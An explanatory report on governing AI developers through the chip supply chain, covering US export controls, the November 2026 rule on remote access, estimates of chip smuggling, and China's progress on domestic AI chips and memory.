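# Governing AI developers outside a shared global supply chain

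## What governments gain when AI developers share one supply chain

Compute governance is the use of control over computing power, or "compute", to monitor and steer the development of artificial intelligence. Developers train and run large AI models on specialized chips in data centers. Nearly all of the best chips come from one supply chain, which runs through a few firms in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. Governments with authority over those firms can learn who is buying chips and block some buyers. US export rules and many proposals for regulation and international agreements rely on this.

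Some developers are already partly outside the shared chain, and more may follow. A developer is "decoupled" to the extent that it could keep working if it were cut off from the US-allied chain. The power governments lose over such a developer depends on what power they had through the shared chain.

### From design to data center

Engineers design an AI chip as a set of files. They specify what the circuit must do, model its logic, and use design software to convert the model into a physical layout that fits a particular plant's manufacturing process. For a leading chip, this takes a year or longer, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Nvidia dominates design, and its chips supplied over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use at the end of 2025, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview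 from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware. Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei follow. Some of them have outside help, such as Google, whose long-running design partner is Broadcom.

A fabrication plant, or fab, then prints the layout onto silicon wafers. Machines coat a wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, shine ultraviolet light on it through a patterned mask, and etch away the material the pattern leaves exposed. The fab repeats this for each layer, over hundreds of steps. The printing is called lithography, and the finest version uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines. Their main user is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which Epoch AI estimates has about 90% of the world's advanced fabrication. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD all send their designs to TSMC.

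The processor also needs data delivered fast enough that it doesn't sit idle, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) supplies it. Manufacturers stack memory dies (single pieces of silicon) and place the stack right beside the processor, with thousands of tiny wires between them. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make most HBM. It is now the most expensive part of an AI chip. Its share of component costs rose from about half at the start of 2024 to about two-thirds by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026).

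Packaging joins the processor and memory on a thin silicon wiring layer. TSMC also leads in packaging, with a technique called CoWoS, but overflow orders are going to SPIL, Amkor and Intel, according to TrendForce's *AI Ignites Chip Arms Race for Advanced Capacity* (2026).

Finished chips go into data centers that hold thousands of servers. Epoch AI estimates that five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Owners and users are often different firms. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud providers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

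A step dominated by one firm isn't always the one that limits production, and the limiting step changes over time. Epoch AI found that packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. Memory then took its place, with all three suppliers effectively sold out and the shortage likely to last through 2027. Advanced fabrication was less of a constraint, because the four big US chip designers used only about 11% of capacity and could outbid phone and PC makers for more. This matters for governments because a buyer who loses access to a sold-out part can't get it from another supplier.

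### Four properties of compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case for governing AI through hardware. It compares compute with a developer's other inputs (data, algorithms and skilled people) and names four properties that make compute easier to govern.

Compute is detectable because large AI projects use land, electricity and cooling. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which was large when Sastry and colleagues wrote, draws more than 25 megawatts. By the end of 2025, OpenAI's computing fleet drew about 1,900 megawatts, enough to power roughly 1.5 million American homes.

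Computing power is excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. Two users also cannot have the same computing time at once. But once someone publishes data or an algorithm, anyone can copy it at almost no cost. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed.

Compute is also quantifiable. Inspectors can count chips and measure their speed, which nobody can do for a research team's talent. The supply of compute is also concentrated, for the reasons already given. Sastry and colleagues rate compute "high" on all four properties and no other input "high" on any of them. They conclude that controlling compute can help governments see AI development more clearly, influence who does it, and enforce rules.

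The argument's proponents acknowledge its limits. A state could hide a data center underground or inside another industrial site. Finding a data center also does not reveal what runs in it, and most large ones host ordinary computing as well as AI.

Sastry and colleagues argue that the fourth property, concentration, strengthens the other three. Those three are therefore weaker for developers outside the shared supply chain, though not equally so.

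Of the advantages a shared supply chain gives governments, the ability to detect data centers depends on it least. A data center needs power and gives off heat whoever made its chips. A developer limited to older chip designs may even be easier to spot, because older chips use more electricity for the same work. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, uses roughly three times as much electricity as its B200, released in 2024, to do the same computation.

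An inspector inside a data center can count chips of any origin, but most counting from outside relies on suppliers' records. Epoch AI, for example, starts its public estimates of Nvidia and AMD chip sales from the revenue those companies report, and works out who owns the Nvidia chips partly from Nvidia's remarks about its largest customers. Governments can demand far more, such as shipping records or the names of cloud customers. Sastry and colleagues discuss both an international chip registry and mandatory reports from cloud providers. A chipmaker in a rival state does not have to provide any of this information.

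When a developer works outside the shared supply chain, excludability, the power to deny it computing hardware, passes to its host state, meaning the state whose territory and law it works under. That government can still order a machine unplugged or a shipment refused. It may find this easier than before, because a national chip industry can be at least as concentrated as the global one. Foreign governments lose the power almost entirely, unless they can persuade the host state to use it for them.

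### Units of compute

Compute is countable, so rules and estimates can use numbers. A common unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. Total FLOP measures the size of a training run, while FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip.

An H100-equivalent is the compute of one Nvidia H100, a chip that first shipped in 2022 and performs about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second at 8-bit precision. Analysts use the unit to add up the compute of different chips. Epoch AI converts each chip using its highest rated 8-bit speed and warns that a chip's actual usefulness varies with the workload. Memory and software can make two chips with the same rating perform quite differently. OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

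A compute threshold is an amount of compute above which a rule applies, for example a duty to report a training run. Take a hypothetical threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and assume that chips in training reach 40% of their top speed. Each H100 then does 8 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second, so the threshold equals about 1.45 million chip-days:

10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (8 × 10<sup>14</sup> × 86,400) ≈ 1.45 million

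A developer with 20,000 H100s would cross the threshold in about 72 days. OpenAI could cross it in under a day if it devoted all its chips to the task. A regulator who knows how many chips a developer has can therefore work out how soon it could break such a rule, instead of having to take the developer's word.

### Watching and cutting off

Chips are one example of a pattern political scientists had already described in finance and communications. In *Weaponized Interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) observe that global economic networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because each new user gains most by joining where others already are. Businesses build the hubs for efficiency, but states with authority over the hubs can then use them for coercion in two ways.

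A state can use a hub in a network in two ways. In the "panopticon effect", named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a central observer can watch everyone, the state collects information that passes through the hub. In the "chokepoint effect", it limits or penalizes others' use of the hub. For chips, these effects become the power to monitor developers and to influence them.

Farrell and Newman argue that a state with a hub on its territory also needs the legal institutions to give the hub orders, and that where hubs lie in several countries, those countries may have to act together. One of their two cases is SWIFT, a cooperative based near Brussels that carries payment messages among some 11,000 financial institutions. The United States and its European allies could both read its traffic and expel banks from it, so long as they agreed. In the other case, the internet,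 the United States could gather information from the companies at the center but had no domestic institutions for cutting other countries off.

AI chips resemble SWIFT more than the internet, since the United States and several allies already have laws for refusing exports. These governments need one another's cooperation, though, because the United States has direct authority over Nvidia, but ASML is Dutch and TSMC is Taiwanese. The chokepoint is also weaker than SWIFT's because a developer refused new chips can keep using its old ones for years, whereas a bank expelled from SWIFT loses the service that day. Epoch AI found that the median time between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years.

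Hubs also do not last forever. Before the First World War, Britain had a near monopoly on the infrastructure for international trade communications, including undersea telegraph cables, and Germany responded by trying to develop wireless. Farrell and Newman treat networks as hard to change in the short to medium term and leave the longer term open. An attempt to build a second chip supply chain is the same kind of response as Germany's, but much more expensive.

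### When a threat to cut off works

In *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, Drezner (2020) defines weaponized interdependence by its result, a bargaining advantage over others in the network. A chip supplier's government has that advantage over a developer only if being cut off would be worse for the developer than complying. Otherwise, the government can still deny chips, which may slow the developer down, but it cannot expect the developer to change its behavior.

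Threats are uncertain, so the condition can be put a little more exactly. Let *L* be the developer's loss if the chain cuts it off, and *C* the cost of complying. Let *p* be the chance of a cut-off if the developer defies the demand, and *q* the chance of one even if it complies. A developer that simply weighs costs will comply when

(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *C*

Suppose that compliance would cost a company $1 billion and a supply cut-off would cost it $5 billion, and that the chance of a cut-off is 50% if the company defies the supplier's government and 10% if it complies. Defiance then adds $2 billion in expected losses, so the company does better to comply. If a domestic chipmaker begins selling worse but usable chips, and the loss from a cut-off falls to $2 billion, defiance adds only $0.8 billion. That is less than the cost of compliance, so the threat of a cut-off no longer gives the company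 enough reason to comply, even though the supplier's government has the same legal powers as before.

The *q* in the formula matters because a developer that expects to lose its chips whatever it does has no reason to comply. A government that imposes a permanent embargo can therefore reduce a developer's compute but give up its influence over that developer, unless it offers to lift the embargo in return for something.

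A government can still monitor a developer that it can no longer pressure, as long as the developer's purchases or rentals leave a record with someone who will share it.

### Four ways to be outside the chain

China is the leading example of a state that makes its own chips. Huawei accounted for roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025. Developers are beyond the chokepoint to the extent that such an industry can supply them, and allied suppliers have no record of those purchases.

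A developer in a third country might buy its chips from a chipmaking state other than the United States. This would put it out of Washington's reach, but it would still depend on a foreign supplier, whose government could monitor it and threaten to cut it off. An agreement between the two chipmaking states would put the developer within reach of both governments.

Other actors already hold the chips they need, which they may have bought legally before a ban or had smuggled in. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total compute. These actors still depend on the supply chain for replacements and upgrades, so a threat to cut them off becomes stronger as their chips age.

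Finally, some developers need few chips. Sastry and colleagues note that specialized systems can be impressive in their own domains with much less compute than frontier models, and running a single copy of a large trained model takes perhaps a few dozen chips. Such a developer may well use Nvidia hardware, but its orders are too small to stand out in a supplier's records, and it can buy replacements from resellers for any chips it loses. Governments can't rely even on detectability for this group, since a few dozen chips need no special building or power line.

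The categories overlap, and independence comes in degrees within each. It can also differ between production steps, so a country may design its own chips but depend on outside suppliers for fabrication and memory. Huawei's leading chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, was a Chinese design, but a teardown cited by Epoch AI (2026) found that it contained processor dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix.

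How quickly a cut-off hurts a country also depends on which step of the supply chain it still relies on others for. Withholding finished chips takes effect with the next delivery. Withholding memory stops production once stockpiles run out. Withholding lithography machines does little at first, because installed machines keep working, but over the years it limits how good every chip from the country's fabs can be.

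## How export controls reach AI developers, and where that reach ends

The United States uses its position in the chip supply chain to exert legal power mainly through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues and enforces. The EAR govern goods, software and technology, so they affect an AI developer only through something it wants to buy, receive or use. They also apply only if there is a link to the United States, through the item itself, how it was made, or the people and companies involved.

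### The link to the United States

An item can come under the EAR in four ways, according to the law firm briefing *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing* (Mondaq). It can originate in the United States or be shipped from there. A foreign item can also be covered if it contains more than a set share of US content, generally 25%, or 10% for destinations under sanctions. Even with no US content, it can be covered if it is the "direct product" of certain US technology or production equipment.

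The foreign direct product rule, which covers that last case, matters a great deal for AI chips because TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan. According to Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology*, a foreign-made item is a direct product if it results directly from US software or technology, or if it comes from a plant where US equipment is essential to production. If a fab in Taiwan uses an essential American machine to make a chip for a British designer, the United States can require a license before anyone ships the chip to China, even if it contains no American parts. Each version of the rule also specifies which products and which buyers or destinations it covers, so one American machine doesn't bring a factory's whole output under US control.

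In December 2024, BIS widened the test to extend US jurisdiction to certain foreign-made chipmaking machines bound for China and other countries under a US arms embargo, and to goods for some blacklisted companies. For certain machines, it also dropped the minimum share of US content, so any amount is enough to bring them under US jurisdiction.

### When an exporter needs a license

Whether an item subject to the EAR needs a license depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it.

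On the BIS control list, entry 3A090 covers advanced AI chips and entry 4A090 covers computers that contain them. A chip's main score is its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. An H100 does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Chips can usually do about twice as many operations per second at half the bit length, so the score stays about the same whichever precision the maker quotes.

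A license requirement can also depend on who receives the item. The Entity List names foreign companies that cannot receive items under the EAR without a license from BIS. Huawei has been on it since 2019. In September 2025, BIS extended the restriction to any foreign company at least half owned by listed companies, which added many thousands of firms, according to Winston & Strawn's *The BIS 50 Percent Ownership Rule* (2025). Six weeks later, BIS suspended the ownership rule until November 9, 2026 (Federal Register, 2025).

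Sellers of advanced chips need a license to supply any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or "Country Group D:5", even if the company is not on any list. Country Group D:5 consists of China, Russia, Iran and 19 other countries under a US arms embargo. A seller therefore needs a license to supply a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia, just as it does to supply the parent.

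End-use controls cover goods that would otherwise need no license. An exporter needs a license if it knows that the goods will serve a restricted purpose, such as making advanced chips in China. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that they will, so a seller can't protect itself by not asking how the goods will be used.

The Entity List and the headquarters rule both apply only to items subject to the EAR. A listed company can still buy a machine with no US link and sell its own products. BIS also restricts what US companies and citizens may do for China's advanced chip industry. That restriction depends on who does the work, so it no longer covers a job once the American doing it quits or a foreigner takes over.

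### From the first chip controls to licensed sales

The modern controls date from October 7, 2022. US policy had been to stay a couple of generations ahead of competitors in key technologies. Shortly before the controls were issued, Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, said this was no longer enough for advanced chips and that the United States must keep as large a lead as possible. Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls To Limit The Development And Production* describes the rules as unusual because the United States acted alone, targeted one country, and controlled essentially commercial goods.

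Nvidia has repeatedly designed chips to stay within the limits. A year after the first controls, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the performance criteria and added the headquarters test. Nvidia then developed the compliant H20, and China imported H20s equivalent to about 220,000 H100s before the United States imposed a license requirement in April 2025. The United States lifted that requirement in July, but by then China had begun to discourage its companies from buying American chips, and it restricted H20 imports.

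In January 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips and a control on the trained parameters of some AI models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce this "AI Diffusion Rule" and formally rescinded most of it in November 2026.

The United States loosened its chip export policy toward China in January 2026. Until then, BIS had presumed it would refuse licenses for chips like Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for chips below 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth. The MI325X, at 20,919 TPP, only just qualifies. Shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half the quantity sold to US customers for domestic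 use. Buyers must also screen their own customers, and a third party must test the chips in the United States. The more powerful Blackwell and Rubin chips remain off limits.

Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, only about 2% of its revenue, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. In November the company said it had stopped shipping them, but gave no reason.

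The Chinese government was also an obstacle. The United States had approved ten Chinese buyers, but about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland, according to Reuters figures in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). An H200 has the same TPP as an H100, so those chips would add roughly 30% to the compute Epoch AI estimates China had at the end of 2025. A US license therefore gives Washington influence over a Chinese developer only if the developer wants the chips and the Chinese government lets them in.

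### Rented computing and the rule of November 2026

A company barred from buying a chip can still rent time on one. In 2009 and 2014, BIS told the industry that selling computing capacity was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. Data centers in Southeast Asia could therefore buy Nvidia chips and use them to serve Chinese companies. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports a forecast by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that overseas rental would supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and nearly a third by the end of 2027.

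A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is the first explicit attempt to control this. It requires a license to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to any data center abroad that gives companies from the embargoed countries or Macau access to more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP". Aggregate TPP is the sum of the chips' scores, so for H100s the limit works out as

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

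A data center can rent 757 H100s to Chinese companies without crossing it. The equivalents for other chips come from National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026):

| Chip | TPP | Number that exceeds the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

This limit is less than half of what the AI Diffusion Rule would have let each customer buy per year without a license. On the assumptions used earlier, a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP takes about 1.45 million H100-days, which is more than five years on 758 H100s. A developer can do useful research and serve customers with that many chips, but it can't train a frontier model on them in a reasonable time.

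An operator can't avoid the limit by dividing the work between sites, because the rule counts "linked data centers" together. These are sites that use a network to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single whole, and a digital link is enough to qualify.

The rule also applies after delivery. Suppose a Malaysian operator rents 500 H100s to a Chinese company and later offers the company 300 more, bringing the total to about 12.7 million TPP. Although no chip has moved, BIS treats the change of use as a "transfer (in-country)", and the operator needs authorization for it even if the operator had no part in importing the chips.

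Sellers do much of the enforcement. To show that it doesn't know of a restricted use, a seller must obtain evidence of how the data center checks its customers, including whether anyone in an embargoed country owns or controls them. If the data center can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a violation unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. Nvidia and the server makers therefore collect information about foreign cloud customers that BIS has few other ways to get.

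The rule adds a separate license requirement for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers more likely than most countries to let chips through to prohibited users. Companies with a US headquarters or parent are exempt if their suppliers send BIS monthly reports that name the parties, the destination and the number of chips. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) says that chips sent to the United Arab Emirates also need a license, with an exception for preapproved companies.

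Some rented computing remains outside the rule. The rule exempts systems that only rank or recommend commercial products and content, if the exporter reports the arrangement. Its text also does not cover a Chinese company that rents chips in a data center in the United States, because those chips have not left the country.

### The dispute over legal authority

Data centers that already provided "significant" computing to Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". It is unclear what the license would permit. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule never identifies the prohibition the license would lift.

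BIS may lack the authority to regulate rented computing at all. Its authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would add power over cloud access, and WilmerHale infers that the agency thought it needed a new law. The House passed a bill to this effect, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), but it has not become law. There was also disagreement inside the government. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. Stan's *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

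BIS also maintains that an October 2023 rule already imposed part of the prohibition. That rule required a license for chips "for an entity" with Chinese headquarters, and BIS now reads those words to include a Chinese company that rents more than half of a data center's computing. It wants companies that broke the rule under this reading to report themselves. The National Law Review article calls the effect retroactive, since many in the industry had relied on the earlier advice, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the claims about past deployments "contestable".

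BIS has a stronger legal claim over new shipments than over chips already abroad. A license requirement on a new shipment applies to a physical export, which BIS has always regulated, but to control chips already abroad it has to treat a change in who logs in as a transfer of hardware. BIS would keep some influence even if it lost in court. A data center in Johor that expects to buy Nvidia's next generation of chips has good reason to comply with a rule of doubtful legality, though much less if it can buy the chips it needs from another supplier.

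### Smuggled chips

Export controls work only if someone knows where the chips go. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents (90% interval 290,000 to 1.6 million) were smuggled into China through 2025. The estimate covers only chips that physically entered the country and excludes overseas rental.

Every smuggled chip has to leave the legitimate supply chain and then reach a user in China, so Epoch AI estimated the total from both ends. At the export end, it added up the smuggling alleged in indictments and news investigations, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases accounted for nearly nine-tenths of that, one against employees of the server maker Supermicro and one concerning Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations. Epoch AI reduced the total for claims that may be false and chips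 that may never have reached China, then increased it for undetected smuggling, which gave a median estimate of 530,000.

At the Chinese end, Epoch AI multiplied the number of vendors by the number of chips each sells, which gave a median of 700,000. Journalists had found dozens of sellers, with deals ranging from a few chips to thousands. Both calculations were simulations that repeatedly drew random values for the uncertain inputs, and Epoch AI combined the results, giving more weight to the export side.

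The detection rate is the weakest input. Epoch AI assumed that the authorities and the press had discovered about a quarter of the smuggling, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but it considers rates from 10% to 80% plausible. Earlier estimates of the total smuggled fall in the same range as Epoch AI's. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, arrived at 452,000 H100-equivalents. This agreement adds less support than independent estimates would, because ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both built on a 2024 estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

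The top of the interval is more than five times the bottom, even though a US company designed and sold the chips. The US government presumably knows more than the public does, but it can be slow to act on what it knows. According to The Korea Times, the Commerce Department opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025.

The Megaspeed case also shows how much investigators depend on the seller. The company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and Nvidia found about 86,000 at its sites. The other 50,000 or so were known to be unaccounted for because records from the supplier's side of the trade showed how many chips there should have been. US officials have no such records for a Chinese chipmaker's deliveries.

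### Chinese-made chips

US rules can apply to a chip designed in China if TSMC or another foreign fab makes it, because the fab uses American equipment. The November rule tightened this control as well. BIS presumes that certain advanced chips are restricted data-center chips. The rule removed two ways for fabs and packaging companies to overcome that presumption when the designer or its ultimate parent is in China or some other countries, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). In those cases, the designer must generally have BIS's approval or authorization. If it has neither, the fab also needs a license to deliver its restricted chips anywhere in the world.

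Suppose a company in China builds a cluster of 10,000 AI chips that a Chinese fab made to a Chinese design. The chips did not originate in the United States or pass through it, and they may contain no US parts. In that case, only the foreign direct product rule could bring them under the EAR. If it does not, the Entity List, the headquarters test and the 12,000,000 TPP limit do not apply to the cluster, whatever its size, because each covers only items under the EAR.

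In guidance issued on May 13, 2025, BIS claimed that US export controls probably apply to advanced Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend line. Mondaq's *BIS Lays Groundwork For More 'High Probability'‑Based Enforcement* (2025) explains the reasoning. BIS believes that US software or technology probably went into the design or production of these chips. If so, they are direct products, and someone probably needed a license to design or make them. General Prohibition 10 forbids dealing in or using an item when one knows that someone violated the EAR in connection with it. A data center anywhere that runs Ascend chips designed or made without a required license could therefore face fines, prison sentences for its staff or the loss of access to US goods. BIS advised companies to confirm that the supplier has the necessary authorizations before using the chips.

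The claim was plausible when BIS made it, because the Ascend 910C contained processor dies from TSMC, whose fabs use American machines. But BIS wrote only that the rule "likely" applies. It inferred this from how common US technology was in Chinese chip production, and did not trace particular chips to particular machines.

The guidance matters more to companies that need other things from the United States. A cloud provider in the Gulf that runs thousands of Nvidia chips could lose its main supplier if it bought a few racks of Ascends. Banks are exposed too, since General Prohibition 10 also covers financing. A Chinese developer that can't buy the best US chips anyway, and whose government keeps American inspectors out, has little to lose by ignoring the guidance.

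The legal claim will weaken as Chinese manufacturers replace foreign equipment. On paper this happens late, because one essential American machine in a production line can be enough to make the line's chips direct products. A fab could replace nine-tenths of its tools and still fall under the rule. Even a fab that replaces all of them may still be covered if the new tools rely on American technology.

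In practice the claim weakens earlier, because it rests on a probability. When nearly every advanced fab relies on American tools, BIS can presume that any given chip was made with them. Once some production lines have none, BIS can no longer presume this about their chips and needs evidence about a particular factory inside China, where it can't inspect. The operator of a foreign data center accused of using illegal chips could then reasonably reply that nobody has shown they are illegal. If a line uses no US equipment, software or technology at all, the foreign direct product rule does not cover its chips, however powerful they are. How close China is to that point depends on its fabs, its memory makers and the machines that both still buy from abroad.

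## How independent China's AI chip supply is, and whether export controls hasten it

By late 2026, Chinese companies could design and fabricate AI chips in China, but they could not yet make enough of the memory those chips need, and their fabs still used foreign machines. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much less powerful, so its output is equivalent to about 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million.

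### Chip design

Huawei's main new chip of 2026, the Ascend 950, performs about 10<sup>15</sup> 8-bit operations per second, half as many as Nvidia's H100 from 2022. At 4-bit precision, Nvidia's B300 is nearly seven times as fast as the 950. The chip comes in two versions. The 950PR has slower memory and suits the stage when a running model reads the user's prompt. The 950DT, due in the last quarter of 2026, has 2.5 times the memory bandwidth and suits work that moves more data, including training.

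The 950 is weaker than Huawei's best chip of 2025, the 910C. CFR's *China’s AI Chip Deficit* (2025), an analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations, takes this as a possible sign that Chinese fabs are struggling. Epoch AI's explanation is similar. TSMC made many of the 910C's processor dies, but Huawei now relies mainly on Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's leading fab company, and smaller dies suit a less reliable process. If defects land on a wafer at random, the share of dies that have none is

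yield = e<sup>−*A* × *D*</sup>

where *A* is the area of a die and *D* is the average number of defects per unit of area. The 910C has two dies of about 6.65 square centimeters each, and the 950 has two of about 4. With an illustrative 0.2 defects per square centimeter, 26% of the larger dies would work and 45% of the smaller ones. Huawei gives up speed per chip and gets more working chips from each wafer.

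Huawei then makes up some of the lost speed by connecting more chips. Its CloudMatrix 384 system joins 384 Ascend chips, while Nvidia's comparable system joins 72. Huawei said in September 2026 that customers had deployed more than 1,000 systems built on the 910C, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026).

The performance gap between Nvidia's and Huawei's best chips will probably grow. CFR calculated from both companies' published plans that Nvidia's best chips would go from about five times as powerful as Huawei's in late 2025 to 17 times as powerful in the second half of 2027. Huawei has since moved up the release of its next chip, the 960, by three quarters to early 2027, which could narrow the gap for part of that year. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030.

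Other Chinese companies design AI chips. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, has shipped 560,000, according to ITHome's *阿里巴巴 CEO 吴泳铭：千问已在平头哥芯片训练下一代模型* (2026). Its next chip, the V900, should reach mass production in early 2027 with three times the performance of the current one. China depends less on other countries for chip design than for any other step, although BIS suspects that Chinese chips were designed or produced with US technology.

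### Fabrication without EUV

SMIC makes the Ascend 950 on a process called N+3, which fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimeter. The TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits about twice as many. SMIC has no extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, so it prints with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, which has a longer wavelength and can't draw the finest lines in one pass. SMIC therefore splits a layer's pattern across several masks and exposes the wafer once for each. Every extra pass takes machine time and adds a chance of error.

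Firm figures for SMIC's yield are old. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, July 2025) put it below 50% for this class of process, compared with 90% at TSMC. *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (Tom's Hardware, spring 2026) still described SMIC as getting substantially fewer good dies from each wafer.

Low yields make Chinese chips expensive, but the supply of processor dies probably doesn't limit Huawei's output. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, forecast that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and that Huawei's Ascend chips would need at most 20,000 of them. SMIC is also developing denser processes, but Epoch AI expects the next one to increase transistor density by only about 20%, while TSMC keeps its roughly two-to-one lead.

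Until recently, much of this step took place abroad. According to CFR, TSMC made nearly three million Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, in breach of the controls. Blablová and Rahman report that the orders came through intermediaries, including the Chinese firm Sophgo, and that TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo and reported the matter. In Epoch AI's model, Huawei uses up its foreign stockpile in 2026. After that, the main foreign input to fabrication is the machinery.

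### Memory

The United States banned the sale of HBM to China in December 2024. Chinese memory makers could not make enough to replace it, so Huawei has relied on stockpiles, smuggling and chips designed to use other kinds of memory. Epoch AI estimated how many chips each source would support in 2026. The last column converts these chip counts into compute, using each chip's rated speed.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Likely source of memory | H100-equivalents |
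|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Chinese memory other than HBM | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Samsung HBM stockpiled in 2024, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |

On these figures, more than 40% of the compute Huawei produces in 2026 comes from chips that contain foreign memory. The largest entry, the 950PR, is also uncertain. Epoch AI infers from the chip's low bandwidth, and from a purported photograph of it, that it doesn't use HBM. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) lists a Huawei card built on the 950PR as carrying 112 gigabytes of HBM, and notes that Huawei does not name the supplier.

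ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) is the main hope for a domestic supply of HBM. It is China's largest maker of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, and HBM uses DRAM dies. CXMT is now trying to make HBM3E, a generation that SK Hynix and Samsung began selling in 2024. *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (Hess, 2026) reported in October that the company planned to start production even though only 20% to 30% of its output worked. SK Hynix's yield is about 70%. In tests, CXMT's product performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation. The chip designers T-Head and Cambricon are testing samples, according to *China's CXMT starts HBM3E production amid US semiconductor curbs* (Asianet Newsable, 2026). If the tests succeed, they plan to use the memory in commercial chips in 2027.

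CXMT can afford to expand. A worldwide memory shortage helped it earn 132 billion yuan ($19.6 billion) in the first nine months of 2026, after a loss a year earlier. The plant it is building in Shanghai to stack and package HBM is due by the end of the year.

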